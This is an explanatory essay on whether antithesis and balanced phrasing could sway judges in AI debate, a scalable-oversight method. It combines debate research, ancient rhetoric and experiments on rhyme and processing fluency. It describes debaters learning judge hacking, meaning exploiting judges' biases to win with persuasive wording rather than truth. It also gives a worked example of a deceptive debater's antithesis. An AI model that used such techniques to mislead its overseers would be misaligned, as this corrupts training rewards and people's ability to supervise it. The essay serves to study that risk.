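# Can antithesis mislead the judge in AI debate?

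## How does debate-based oversight work, and what does it ask of the judge?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposed answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since tried many versions of it. Every version depends on the judge's decision, and a judge who prefers the better-phrased case to the better-supported one will sometimes pick the wrong answer. Antithesis, which sets opposed ideas against each other in balanced phrases, is one of the oldest ways to make a case persuasive. Whether it could mislead a judge in AI debate depends on what judges have to do and how their verdicts are then used.

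### Answers that nobody can check alone

Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score a model's answers and training makes the better-scored kind more common. This works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving and colleagues begin by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can label a photograph, so a model can learn that task by copying. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences, the result of which even an expert would find very hard to judge directly. Scalable oversight is the search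 for training methods that still work in such cases.

During training, a model loses reward for the mistakes its reviewers notice but not for the ones they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that, in AI systems that do research, the remaining mistakes are therefore concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. This makes missed errors a bigger problem than they would be if they occurred at random.

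In debate, a second system points out flaws in the first system's answer. Since an alleged flaw may not be real, the first system can reply, and the two continue taking turns until the disagreement is narrow enough for the judge to assess.

### The game and its logic

In its simplest form the 2018 protocol has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question, *q*.
2. Each states an answer, *a*₀ or *a*₁.
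3. They take turns making short statements, *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The winner collects the reward. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

The reward in step 5 depends on the judge's decision, not on the truth, so a debater who is right earns it only if the judge agrees. The judge's instructions do refer to the truth. One suggested wording is that the winner is the debater who said the most useful true thing. In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one.

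Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins. The judge doesn't need to hear about beaches or the price of flights, because a strong debater picks the objection most likely to succeed. If that objection fails, the judge has some evidence that the others would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play a single game, even without understanding the moves.

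The formal argument replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* that takes a statement and returns "true" or "false". Alone, *H* can answer only the questions it can compute, which form the class P. If an AI system supplies a solution *x* and *H* checks it, together they can answer questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), the class NP. Adding an opponent changes the form to ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Alice wins if she has a move *x* for which *H* returns "true" whatever reply *y* Bob makes. If the number of alternating moves may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

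Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks a part with a wrong count, and they continue until one number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality.

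Irving and colleagues call this result only an analogy. The theorem allows one to choose a suitable judge for each problem, whereas a human judge already has habits. The judge in the proof, *H*, also checks the last step without error, regardless of how elegantly it is worded.

### What the central claim assumes

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's equilibria, the points where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

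A refutation helps only if the judge recognises it as one. The claim therefore assumes a judge who can assess at least the last and smallest point in dispute. The judge must also give up a first impression when the argument turns against it, as someone who liked the idea of Bali would have had to do if the passport objection had stood. Finally, the judge must count an exposed flaw against a case even when the rest of it remains attractive. Irving and colleagues were uneasy about this last requirement. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. They also discuss belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks, and they concede that rewarding an AI system for being convincing sounds much like training it to deceive.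 Their main defence is that the opponent has a strong incentive to expose a deception.

Sometimes the opponent cannot refute a wrong argument. In experiments with human debaters arguing over physics problems, Beth Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran into what researchers now call obfuscated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) describes these as long, complicated chains of argument for a wrong answer, against which the correct debater has no short and simple rebuttal. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that none of the debaters in those experiments, including the liar, could find the flaw, and that the field still has no good solution. Even a fair-minded judge would be stuck, because neither debater presents the refutation. Phrasing raises a different worry, that the judge may prefer the wrong side even when the other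 debater has refuted it in full.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), published a year after the original debate proposal, asked whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. Irving and Askell argued that debate can help a judge decide questions they couldn't decide alone, provided the judge can follow an argument and drop a bias once someone exposes it. But if the judge welcomes flattering evidence and resists correction, the debaters' best strategy is to exploit those weaknesses, and the strongest debater may be the most misleading. They guessed that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, but called this only an intuition and did not claim to know which side of it people fall on. In one of their informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson picked the lying debater as the honest one because of a misunderstanding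 about the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected.

Irving and Askell also asked whether limiting what debaters may say would make debates easier to judge. They said people might judge better when statements are calm and factual than when they are meant to stir strong emotion, but that the opposite could also be true. They wanted experiments to test this.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) wondered whether there are kinds of argument on which human judges keep making errors, however much they practise or are corrected. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute took up such systematic error in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They noted that a judge may be wrong on only a small fraction of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards that fraction. A low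 error rate in everyday use is therefore weak reassurance about a debate between systems that have practised on the judge.

### The versions that experiments use

Experimenters have varied nearly every part of the debate game, so a finding from one version may not apply to another. The most obvious difference is the judge. Irving and colleagues envisioned a human judge, but many experiments use an AI model weaker than the debaters, which costs less and matches plans to have older models supervise newer ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI judges. As the title suggests, the two groups behaved differently, so evidence that a figure of speech sways one kind of judge is only weak evidence that it sways the other.

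Debaters may speak in sequence or simultaneously. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before answering, whereas simultaneous debaters see only the earlier rounds. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that judges tended to favour the second speaker. However, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference between the two formats. The choice could affect wording, since a sequential debater can reverse an opponent's neat sentence immediately, while a simultaneous debater has to wait a round.

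Researchers also need debaters who know more than the judge, and one way to arrange this is to withhold information from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave a science-fiction story to two AI debaters but not to the judge. The judge saw a question about the story, two possible answers and three rounds of argument. Software marked each quotation that matched the story, and the judge had instructions to trust only those. The marks verified the wording of the quotations, but each debater still had up to 150 words a round to interpret them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories in a similar way. Both debaters knew the whole story, each accused a different suspect, and the judge had to name the culprit.

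In another design, one system proposes a single answer and a critic attacks it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player solved a mathematics problem and another argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the final answer was correct. The critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may also agree with the proposed answer, and both players can win or lose, which makes the critic less of an advocate and more of a checker.

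Debate is usually compared with consultancy, a baseline that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. A single consultant argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions, with no opponent to argue back. Experimenters usually run it once for each answer, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, and they also tested an open version in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. The version with assigned answers is still useful for studying rhetoric, because it shows how much a persuasive speaker can sway a judge when unopposed. Comparing that result with a debate measures how much the opponent helps.

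### Verdicts as advice and verdicts as reward

In many of these experiments, the judge reads the debate to help answer a question, and the debaters do not change as a result. If a clever phrase misleads the judge, the judge gets that one question wrong.

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues intended the judge's verdict to serve as a reward during training, after which the system could answer questions without a debate. Kenton and colleagues trained a model this way in their 2026 experiments. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and if six votes favoured the player who proposed the solution, that player received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Training then made whatever earned the higher reward a little more likely.

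When debate is used for training, the model learns from the judge's errors, and some errors do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues, who study debate purely as a way of labelling answers for reward, point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward it deserved. If the judge's errors follow a pattern, a debater can learn to win by exploiting them instead of by being right, which researchers call judge hacking. A turn of phrase that raised a debater's chances of winning by two or three percentage points would be very hard to notice in any single debate, but it could become a habit over thousands of rewarded debates.

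### An invented dispute

Suppose the question is whether the public library in Aldmere, an imaginary town, opened before or after the railway arrived in 1901. The correct answer is "after". Both debaters have seen the town's records, but the judge has not. Two pieces of evidence bear on the question. A stone above the library door is dated 1898. The library admitted its first readers in June 1903, according to the council's minutes for that month.

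The debater for "after" argues, "The minutes record the first readers in June 1903, two years after the railway. The stone shows when the masons were at work, and a building can open years later."

The debater for "before" argues, in plain words: "The date on the stone is 1898, so the library came three years before the railway arrived in 1901. The date in the minutes is 1903, but a clerk wrote it with a pen and may have made a mistake, while the masons carved theirs in stone and it hasn't changed since."

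The debater then makes the same case using antithesis: "The library came in 1898; the railway came in 1901. The clerk wrote his date in ink; the masons cut theirs in stone. A pen can slip; a stone will stay."

The dispute meets several of Irving and Askell's conditions for a useful test: the true answer is known, the false one is plausible, the debaters know more than the judge, and the judge could check the quotations. It is too easy for a real experiment, because one good reply could settle it. Both versions of the wrong case use the same two records and make the same bad inference. The durability of stone has no bearing on whether the doors opened in 1898, and the opponent can point this out in either version. If judges accept the inference more often in the second version, the difference comes from the wording rather than the evidence.

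## What is antithesis, and why did ancient writers think it persuades?

The debater who contrasted the clerk's ink with the masons' stone was using antithesis, a figure that Greek teachers of rhetoric had analysed by the fourth century BC. In Book III of his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle explained how speakers build an antithesis and why audiences like it. Earlier in the work, he listed it among the ways of seeming to prove something without proving it.

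### Opposites in matching halves

Aristotle treats antithesis as a kind of period, his term for a sentence that has a beginning and an end and that a listener can take in at a glance. He contrasts periods with free-running prose, in which a writer adds one statement to the next until there is nothing left to say. Many periods have two parts. A two-part period is antithetical when each part joins one of a pair of opposites to one of another pair, or when a single word governs both opposites.

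One of Aristotle's examples is "the wise men fail and the fools succeed", which contrasts wisdom with folly and failure with success. Another describes the Persian invasion of Greece as a plan "to sail through the mainland and march through the sea". This startling description was accurate, because the Persians had cut a canal through the Athos peninsula and bridged the Hellespont.

According to *The Strategic Use Of Antithesis In The Argumentation Stage* (2006), Aristotle allowed several kinds of opposition: contraries such as good and bad, contradictories such as certain and uncertain, correlatives such as cause and effect, and having or lacking something, as with sight and blindness. He also expected the two halves to match in form. The *Rhetoric to Alexander*, another early Greek handbook, is less strict. It distinguishes opposed thoughts from opposed wording, and by its standard "Let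 the rich and prosperous give to the poor and needy" is an antithesis even without two parallel clauses. BYU's glossary entry *antithesis* also treats parallel structure as common but optional.

### Forms that are easily confused with it

Antithesis requires opposition, not just clauses of equal length. "The council raised the money; the builders raised the walls" is balanced, but its halves don't oppose each other. Aristotle has a separate name for this matching of lengths, parisosis. Antimetabole, which repeats words in reverse order, can also lack opposites, as in "say what you mean and mean what you say".

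Corrective negation, the form "not X but Y", rejects one alternative and asserts another. The two need not be opposites, as in "The library opened not in 1898 but in 1903", which only corrects a date. The *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, an anonymous Latin handbook that *From Figure To Argument* (2006) places in the mid-80s BC, has an example much nearer to antithesis: "That is not economy on your part, but greed". The speaker replaces the name of a virtue with the name of a vice, then defends the replacement by defining both words.

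A false dilemma is a mistake in reasoning that a speaker can make in any style. "Either the stone is wrong or the minutes are wrong" leaves out the possibility that both are right. In *Institutio Oratoria*, a first-century course in rhetoric, the Roman teacher Quintilian warned advocates about a similar mistake. To prove that a slave belongs to someone other than the opponent, an advocate might list every way the opponent could have acquired him, such as birth in the house, purchase, gift, inheritance or capture in war, and rule them out one by one. If the advocate forgets a possibility, Quintilian says, the case fails and the audience laughs.

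Some sentences fit several of these descriptions. Quintilian gives the example "I do not live to eat, but eat to live", which he classes as an antithesis produced by antimetabole. It is also a corrective negation, and it could be called a false dilemma because a person can live partly to eat. A researcher counting uses of "not X but Y" and a researcher counting antitheses would both include this sentence, but only the first would include the correction about the library's date, so their totals would measure somewhat different things.

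### Aristotle's reasons

Some of the appeal Aristotle describes belongs to every well-made period, meaning a sentence with a clear end. He says such a sentence is satisfying because the listener feels at each point that he "has reached some definite conclusion". It is also easy to remember, for much the same reason that verse is easier to remember than prose.

Aristotle says that people easily grasp the significance of opposites, and even more easily when the two are side by side. *The Strategic Use Of Antithesis* discusses the work of Jeanne Fahnestock, a modern scholar of rhetoric, who uses coloured dots to explain why parallel wording helps. Red and green dots are easiest to tell apart on a plain white background, and repeated grammar gives opposed words a similarly uniform setting. She also points out that familiar pairs create expectations. For example, someone who hears "I am tired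 of words" is already waiting for "deeds".

Aristotle's last reason is that an antithesis has the effect of a logical argument. Speakers often refute a claim by setting it beside a conclusion that contradicts it, so that the audience can see that one of the two must be false. Suppose someone says that the Aldmere library was lending books in 1900, and an opponent produces minutes showing that it had no readers until 1903. The two statements cannot both be true, and the minutes give a reason for rejecting the first. An antithesis also sets one statement against another, but it need not include a reason for rejecting either.

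In the next chapter Aristotle adds that people enjoy learning without effort, so they like expressions that give them a new idea quickly. A little later he applies this to antithesis, which he thinks fixes the new idea more firmly in the mind, while brevity conveys it sooner. He doesn't say that ideas learned this way are true, and a false one could give the listener just as much pleasure.

### When a sentence passes for a proof

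The passage that matters most for a judge is in Book II, where Aristotle collects arguments that look sound but are not. It uses his term *enthymeme*, which roughly means an argument suited to a speech. An enthymeme starts from things the audience already accepts and takes only a few steps, since listeners cannot follow a long chain of reasoning. A speaker can leave out what everybody knows. Aristotle says that to show the athlete Dorieus won a crown, it is enough to mention that he won at the Olympic games, because everyone knows what the prize is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme* cautions that a missing premise is not part of the definition, so an enthymeme can be short and still complete.

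Aristotle thought enthymemes were in general the most effective means of persuasion, because we are "most fully persuaded when we consider a thing to have been demonstrated". But we may consider a thing demonstrated when it has not been, so an imitation of an enthymeme may persuade us too.

The first imitation on Aristotle's list depends on wording alone. A speaker can announce "Therefore so-and-so is not true" without having reasoned to that conclusion. In a speech, "a compact and antithetical utterance passes for an enthymeme", because real enthymemes usually sound like that. His example is the line of praise "some he saved -- others he avenged -- the Greeks he freed". The speaker has already proved each of these statements from other facts. Putting them together proves nothing more, but it sounds like a new conclusion. Aristotle presents this as advice for speakers who want to appear to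 be reasoning.

His example is milder than what people usually fear from rhetoric, since every statement in it has support and only the extra conclusion is an illusion. But he says the form of the wording creates the illusion, and a speaker who has proved nothing can use that form too. The library dispute contains such a case: "The clerk wrote his date in ink; the masons cut theirs in stone. A pen can slip; a stone will stay." A judge who feels that this settles the matter has probably reasoned roughly like this.

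1. A written date may be a mistake, whereas a carved date lasts.
2. So the carved date is the more reliable of the two.
3. The carved date is 1898.
4. So the library opened in 1898.

Step 2 follows only if a lasting record is more likely to be accurate. A mason can carve the wrong year, and the error will last for centuries. Step 4 follows only if the date above the door is the date of opening. The debater states neither premise and offers no evidence for either. The gap at step 4 is more serious, because even an accurate stone could refer to the building work. Listeners who are used to supplying familiar facts, as in the case of Dorieus, may supply these premises too, without noticing that they are not facts.

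The words "slip" and "stay" make the gap at step 2 hard to notice. They sound like opposites because "slip" can mean to move and "stay" can mean to keep still. But here "slip" means to make an error and "stay" means to last, and an inscription can contain an error and still last. The next entry in Aristotle's list covers arguments that exploit words with more than one meaning, such as praising dogs by bringing in the Dog Star. The debater combines this trick with a balanced sentence.

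### False oppositions

Aristotle also recognised antitheses whose two halves only seem opposed. He quotes the comic poet Epicharmus, who says that at one time he was some people's guest and at another time they were his hosts. Both halves describe the same situation. Demetrius, in *On Style* (1902 translation), a Greek treatise on prose, says of a version of the same line that its imitation of an antithesis "suggests a desire to mislead". He thinks Epicharmus was probably joking, perhaps at the expense of the rhetoricians.

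The library debater's antithesis is less innocent than Epicharmus's. The years 1898 and 1903 belong to different events, and the honest debater's case depends on both being right. The library debater presents them as rival dates, so that accepting one seems to require rejecting the other. Aristotle compared antithesis to refutation because refutation brings contradictory conclusions together, but this debater has brought together two compatible records and made them look contradictory.

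An unfamiliar opposition can still be true. Fahnestock describes how writers can make new opposites by attaching them to old ones. In her example, a physiologist wrote that the posterior roots of the spinal nerves seemed intended for sensation and the anterior ones for movement. Sensation and movement are not ordinarily opposites, but back and front are, and the sentence matches the new pair to the established one. The physiologist was right about the nerves, but the contrast rested on anatomical evidence that a reader could not have judged from the sentence alone.

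An antithesis can also express a real argument. The *Rhetorica ad Herennium* describes a figure called *contrarium*, in which a speaker uses one of two opposite statements to prove the other. In its example, the speaker asks how a man who has always been hostile to his own interests could be friendly to another person's. This argument has a premise that one can dispute, since some people neglect themselves while looking after others. Quintilian lists arguments from contraries among the ordinary kinds of proof, for example that frugality is good because luxury is evil.

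Demetrius separates an argument from its arrangement by breaking up a period and reordering its words. The period disappears, but an enthymeme inside it remains. He tries this on a sentence by the Athenian orator Demosthenes, who had argued that convicting earlier offenders would have prevented the present illegal proposal, and that convicting its proposer would prevent the next one. Demetrius rewrites the sentence as a plain instruction followed by its reason, and the argument is still there. He concludes that a period as such "is not reasoning at all, but simply a combination of words".

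Rewording the ink and stone antithesis in the same way gives something like the debater's plain version, in which the clerk may have made a mistake and the carving has not changed. This removes the apparent opposition between "slip" and "stay". The argument that remains is poor because nothing connects an unchanged carving with an opening in 1898. Rewording like this can help a judge see how much of an argument there is, though not whether it is good.

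### Ornament, force and visible artifice

Ancient writers disagreed about the main purpose of antithesis. The *Rhetorica ad Herennium* treats it mainly as a way to impress an audience and give a speech distinction, and illustrates it with the reproach "To enemies you show yourself conciliatory, to friends inexorable". According to BYU's outline *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, the work's fourth book became a dictionary of figures for many later authorities, which helped establish antithesis as one ornament among many. Aristotle's remark about false proof does not fit in a catalogue of ornaments.

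Demetrius admits that balance can add charm. Aristotle said he left Athens for Stageira because of "the great king" and went back because of "the great storm", and Demetrius notes that removing either "great" removes the charm. But he thinks the same neatness ruins an angry speech. He complains that when the historian Theopompus denounces the friends of Philip of Macedon as "men-slayers in nature" and "men-harlots in life", the listener pays attention to the workmanship and "forgets to be angry". He finds the fault even in Demosthenes, whose series of contrasts between his opponent's career and his own ("you taught, I attended classes") seems to him trifling when it should be indignant. He also reports that listeners sick of one periodic sentence after another sometimes guess the endings and call them out before the orator reaches them.

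Quintilian comes closest to describing a judge misled by style. He writes that figures may seem to add almost nothing to a proof, yet they make arguments more credible and "steal their way secretly into the minds of the judges". He compares them to feints in sword-fighting, which are harder to parry than a straight thrust. But he says this while introducing figures of thought, such as turning suddenly from the judges to address an opponent. He discusses antithesis later, among figures of speech, so the remark supports a claim about antithesis only by analogy.

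In a passage translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Suspicious Speech and the Pleasure Principle* (2022), Quintilian advises speakers to make the driest material the most pleasurable. He says that an argument arouses less suspicion when it is disguised, and that the audience's pleasure adds much to its credibility. He defends Cicero for including phrases such as "laws keep quiet among arms" in the middle of an argument. Unlike Aristotle, who explained why an antithesis resembles a proof, Quintilian suggests that an attractive sentence can help even if it doesn't resemble one, because people who are enjoying themselves are more willing to believe.

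Yet Quintilian shares Demetrius's worry about visible effort. He says that nobody will put up with an orator who expresses rage or grief in neat antitheses, and that a listener who plainly sees the technique concludes, "The truth is not in him." Even well-formed figures, he says, do harm if a speaker crowds them together. Elsewhere he notes that very common figures have little effect on listeners who are used to them.

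These warnings protect a judge less than they seem to. Demetrius and Quintilian are mostly discussing anger, grief and pity, where polish makes the feeling look insincere. A dispute about when a library opened calls for no strong feeling, so a polished sentence may not look out of place. Their advice also suggests that a speaker may still gain from one well-placed antithesis, even if using ten would backfire. A judge who has learned to distrust showy writing could therefore still be misled by a single antithesis that doesn't seem showy.

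### Whether truth keeps its advantage

Aristotle holds that a compact antithesis can give the appearance of reasoning where there is none. He does not say that it works as well for a false claim as for a true one, and the statements in his example had all been proved. Demetrius and Quintilian say that the figure fails in some settings. The texts therefore support a narrower claim than the summary sometimes given of them, that antithesis persuades whether or not it is true. These writers were all reporting what they had noticed as critics and teachers. Their agreement is a good reason to test the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or how often it changes a verdict.

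In his chapter on false proofs, Aristotle applies the famous charge of "making the worse argument seem the better" to a line of defence associated with the early rhetorician Corax, not to antithesis. A weak man accused of assault says that he was unlikely to have attacked anyone. A strong man accused of the same crime says that he was unlikely to have done it either, since he knew everyone would suspect him. The deception lies in the use of probability, and it would work in plain words, without antithesis.

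In the opening chapter of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle writes that true and just things "have a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites" and are practically always easier to prove and to believe. If judges decide wrongly, he blames the speakers who should have won. The central claim of AI debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, is similar, and both claims depend on somebody arguing the true side competently. Aristotle therefore wants speakers to know how to argue both sides of a question, so that they can answer an opponent who argues unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) explains that the art itself is neutral between true and false positions, and that he plays down the danger of misuse because he thinks the better position is easier to argue for.

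Aristotle has less faith in judges. He says that stirring a judge's anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He thinks citizens in an assembly guard against irrelevant talk because they are deciding their own affairs, while judges in court, who are deciding other people's, listen for their own satisfaction and "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them". A judge in an AI debate is usually in the same position as the judges in court, with no personal stake in a question such as what year a library opened.

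Aristotle's optimism is compatible with his account of false proof. Truth may have a general advantage that a well-phrased sentence sometimes outweighs, particularly if only the side that is wrong uses one. The honest debater in the library dispute could also use antithesis and say, "The stone dates the walls; the minutes date the readers." This is as balanced as the line about ink and stone, and it makes the distinction the other debater left out, between when the library was built and when it opened.

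## Does balanced phrasing make people believe or remember a claim?

Aristotle thought that a compact antithesis could pass for a proof. Psychologists have since tested related figures, mostly rhyme and repeated words, by writing two versions of a saying that mean the same thing and asking people how accurate each one is. These ratings measure belief, which is different from liking a sentence, remembering it, or acting on it. A debate judge has to believe one side more than the other and choose a winner on that basis.

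### Sayings that reverse their own words

Antimetabole, which repeats words in reverse order, is closer to antithesis than rhyme is. Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Beauty and Truth, Truth and Beauty*, in four experiments with 797 participants. They took sayings such as "It's nice to be important, but it's more important to be nice" and swapped some words for synonyms, so the second half became "it's more critical to be kind". In a pilot study, they checked that people didn't already know the sayings and thought the two versions meant the same. Participants in the main experiments read one statement at a time and rated its accuracy.

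The lead author told PsyPost, a psychology news site, how the experiments differed (Kara-Yakoubian (2022), in *Expressions such as “all for one, one for all” are perceived as more accurate*). The first used a nine-point scale and the second a seven-point one. For the third, the researchers reworded one whole half of each saying and left the other half unchanged. For example, "Little things make perfection" became "Small details make flawless results". They ran the fourth in a laboratory with undergraduates, using sayings from the first two, and timed the responses. The mean ratings below come from a poster by Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues.

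| Experiment | Participants | Pairs of statements | Antimetabole | Paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 18 | 6.28 | 6.08 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 206 | 25 | 5.04 | 5.00 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 205 | 30 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 186 | 37 | 4.85 | 4.71 | 0.14 |

The difference was statistically significant in every experiment except the second, but it was very small. It was largest in the first experiment, at about 0.09 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings are spread. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an antimetabole in that experiment would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a paraphrase 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. In the other three experiments, the difference was between about 0.02 and 0.08 of a standard deviation. Rewriting half of every saying in the third experiment changed the wording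 much more than swapping synonyms did in the other three, yet the difference was smaller than in two of them.

These results apply only partly to antithesis. One of the sayings, "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get", is both an antithesis and an antimetabole. Its paraphrase, "Success is getting what you wish. Happiness is wanting what you receive", loses only the reversed words. It is still an antithesis, since it sets success against happiness in two sentences with the same grammar, so a difference in ratings between the two cannot show what the opposition adds. Many antitheses also have no reversed words. For example, "The clerk wrote his date in ink; the masons cut theirs in stone" repeats a sentence pattern but almost no vocabulary.

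### Sayings that rhyme

Earlier experiments on rhyme found a much larger effect than the experiments on antimetabole. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", and wrote two versions of each without the rhyme, such as "Woes unite enemies" and "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty undergraduates each saw every saying in one of its three versions. On a nine-point scale, they gave the rhyming versions a mean accuracy of 6.38, against 5.15 and 5.33 for the others. That gap is five or six times as large as the biggest one for antimetabole. Afterwards the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings describe human behaviour more accurately than non-rhyming ones. All 60 participants said no, and many looked puzzled by the question.

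Some of the gap may come from clumsy paraphrases. "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners", and "Fear encourages a sharp ear" became "Fear encourages sharp listening". A pilot group had agreed that the versions meant the same thing, but readers who gave "bad loaners" a low mark may have been reacting to the odd word as much as to the missing rhyme.

Several of the rhyming sayings are also antitheses. "Those who are poor by condition are rich in ambition" contrasts poverty with wealth, and so does the non-rhyming version, which ends "rich in desire". Because both versions contain the contrast, the experiment measures what the rhyme adds to it.

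Blohm, Dera and Willems, in *Rhyme as reason*, found a similar effect in Dutch. They gave 54 people 48 couplets, each either in its original form or with one rhyming word replaced by a synonym. The readers rated the rhyming couplets as more meaningful. This supports the earlier result but doesn't quite repeat it, because people can find a couplet meaningful without having a view on whether it is true. In advertising research, according to SciTechDaily, people have rated rhyming slogans as more likable, trustworthy and persuasive than slogans without rhyme.

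There is much less evidence on figures of speech than on plain repetition. People are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, and *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes many successful replications of this effect, with material ranging from trivia to fake news and health information. In the original experiment, repetition made both true and false statements more credible. Researchers often explain the effects of repetition and rhyme in the same way.

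### How ease can feel like truth

The explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a statement. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) describes how this ease might lead people to believe a claim. People judge a claim by whether it fits what they know, is consistent, has supporting evidence, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. They can check each of these by examining the details, which takes effort, or by noticing how easily the claim reads. Relying on ease often works, because familiar and coherent material is easier to process. But a clear font also makes material easier to process, and people notice the ease more readily than its cause. In one experiment, people who read the instructions for an exercise routine in a hard-to-read font expected the exercise to be more difficult.

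In the library dispute, a judge might read that the clerk wrote his date in ink and then that the masons cut theirs in stone. The second clause repeats the grammar of the first, so the judge understands it quickly. When deciding whether the argument is sound, the judge might count that ease in its favour, even though the ease comes from the grammar and a debater could phrase a contrary claim the same way.

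Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues tested this explanation in their fourth experiment. Participants took about 10% less time to respond to antimetaboles than to paraphrases, and faster responses went with higher accuracy ratings. Speed accounted for part of the antimetaboles' effect on ratings. The result held when the researchers controlled for how common the key words were. However, response time includes both reading a statement and judging it, so people may also have answered quickly because they already agreed. An antimetabole also uses the same words twice, which could make its second half quicker to read, but most antitheses don't repeat words this way.

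Other results fit the theory less well. In the 1999 rhyme experiment, participants rated the three versions as equally easy to understand, with means of 7.06, 6.83 and 7.11. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggested that people were treating beauty as a sign of truth, a rule they named after Keats's line "beauty is truth, truth beauty". If so, readers could be responding to pleasure rather than ease. Blohm and colleagues also did not find that rhyme sped up reading overall, although differences in how long people looked at the rhyming words partly explained differences in perceived meaning.

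Rhetorical wording can make a sentence harder to understand. In *Rhetorical features facilitate prosodic processing while handicapping ease of semantic comprehension*, Menninghaus, Bohrn and colleagues (2015) took unfamiliar German proverbs with rhyme, metre and extreme brevity, and removed these features in different combinations. In their English example, "East or West, home is best" becomes "Whether it's in the North or South, being at home is best". Readers found the plainest versions the easiest to understand, but they found the rhyming versions more beautiful and the version with all three features the most succinct.

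A sentence can sound pleasant and still be hard to follow. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) found that the effects of fluency, or ease of processing, depend on whether the source of the ease matches the kind of judgement. If so, a pleasant rhythm might add more to a sentence's beauty than to its credibility, and an antithesis would gain the most credibility where it helps the reader understand the meaning.

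Parallel phrasing may well make a sentence easier to understand. In *Parallelisms and deviations*, Menninghaus, Wagner and colleagues (2024) counted the repeated patterns of sound, grammar and meaning in 96 German poems, comic couplets and proverbs. They separately counted departures from normal wording, such as shortened words and unusual word order, and collected ratings from 282 readers. In a statistical model that included both counts, more parallelism predicted better comprehension and more departures from normal wording predicted worse. Beyond a certain point, though, extra parallelism no longer helped readers understand. The effect of departures may explain why the proverbs in the 2015 experiments, which dropped words and bent the grammar to fit the rhyme and metre, were hard to follow. The sentence about ink and stone is parallel but grammatically ordinary, so it should be easy to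 read.

Rhyme had the strongest effect on the ratings in that study, but the parallelism score still predicted liking and comprehension after the researchers controlled for rhyme and metre. This is some evidence that balanced phrasing has an effect of its own. The readers didn't say whether they believed what they read.

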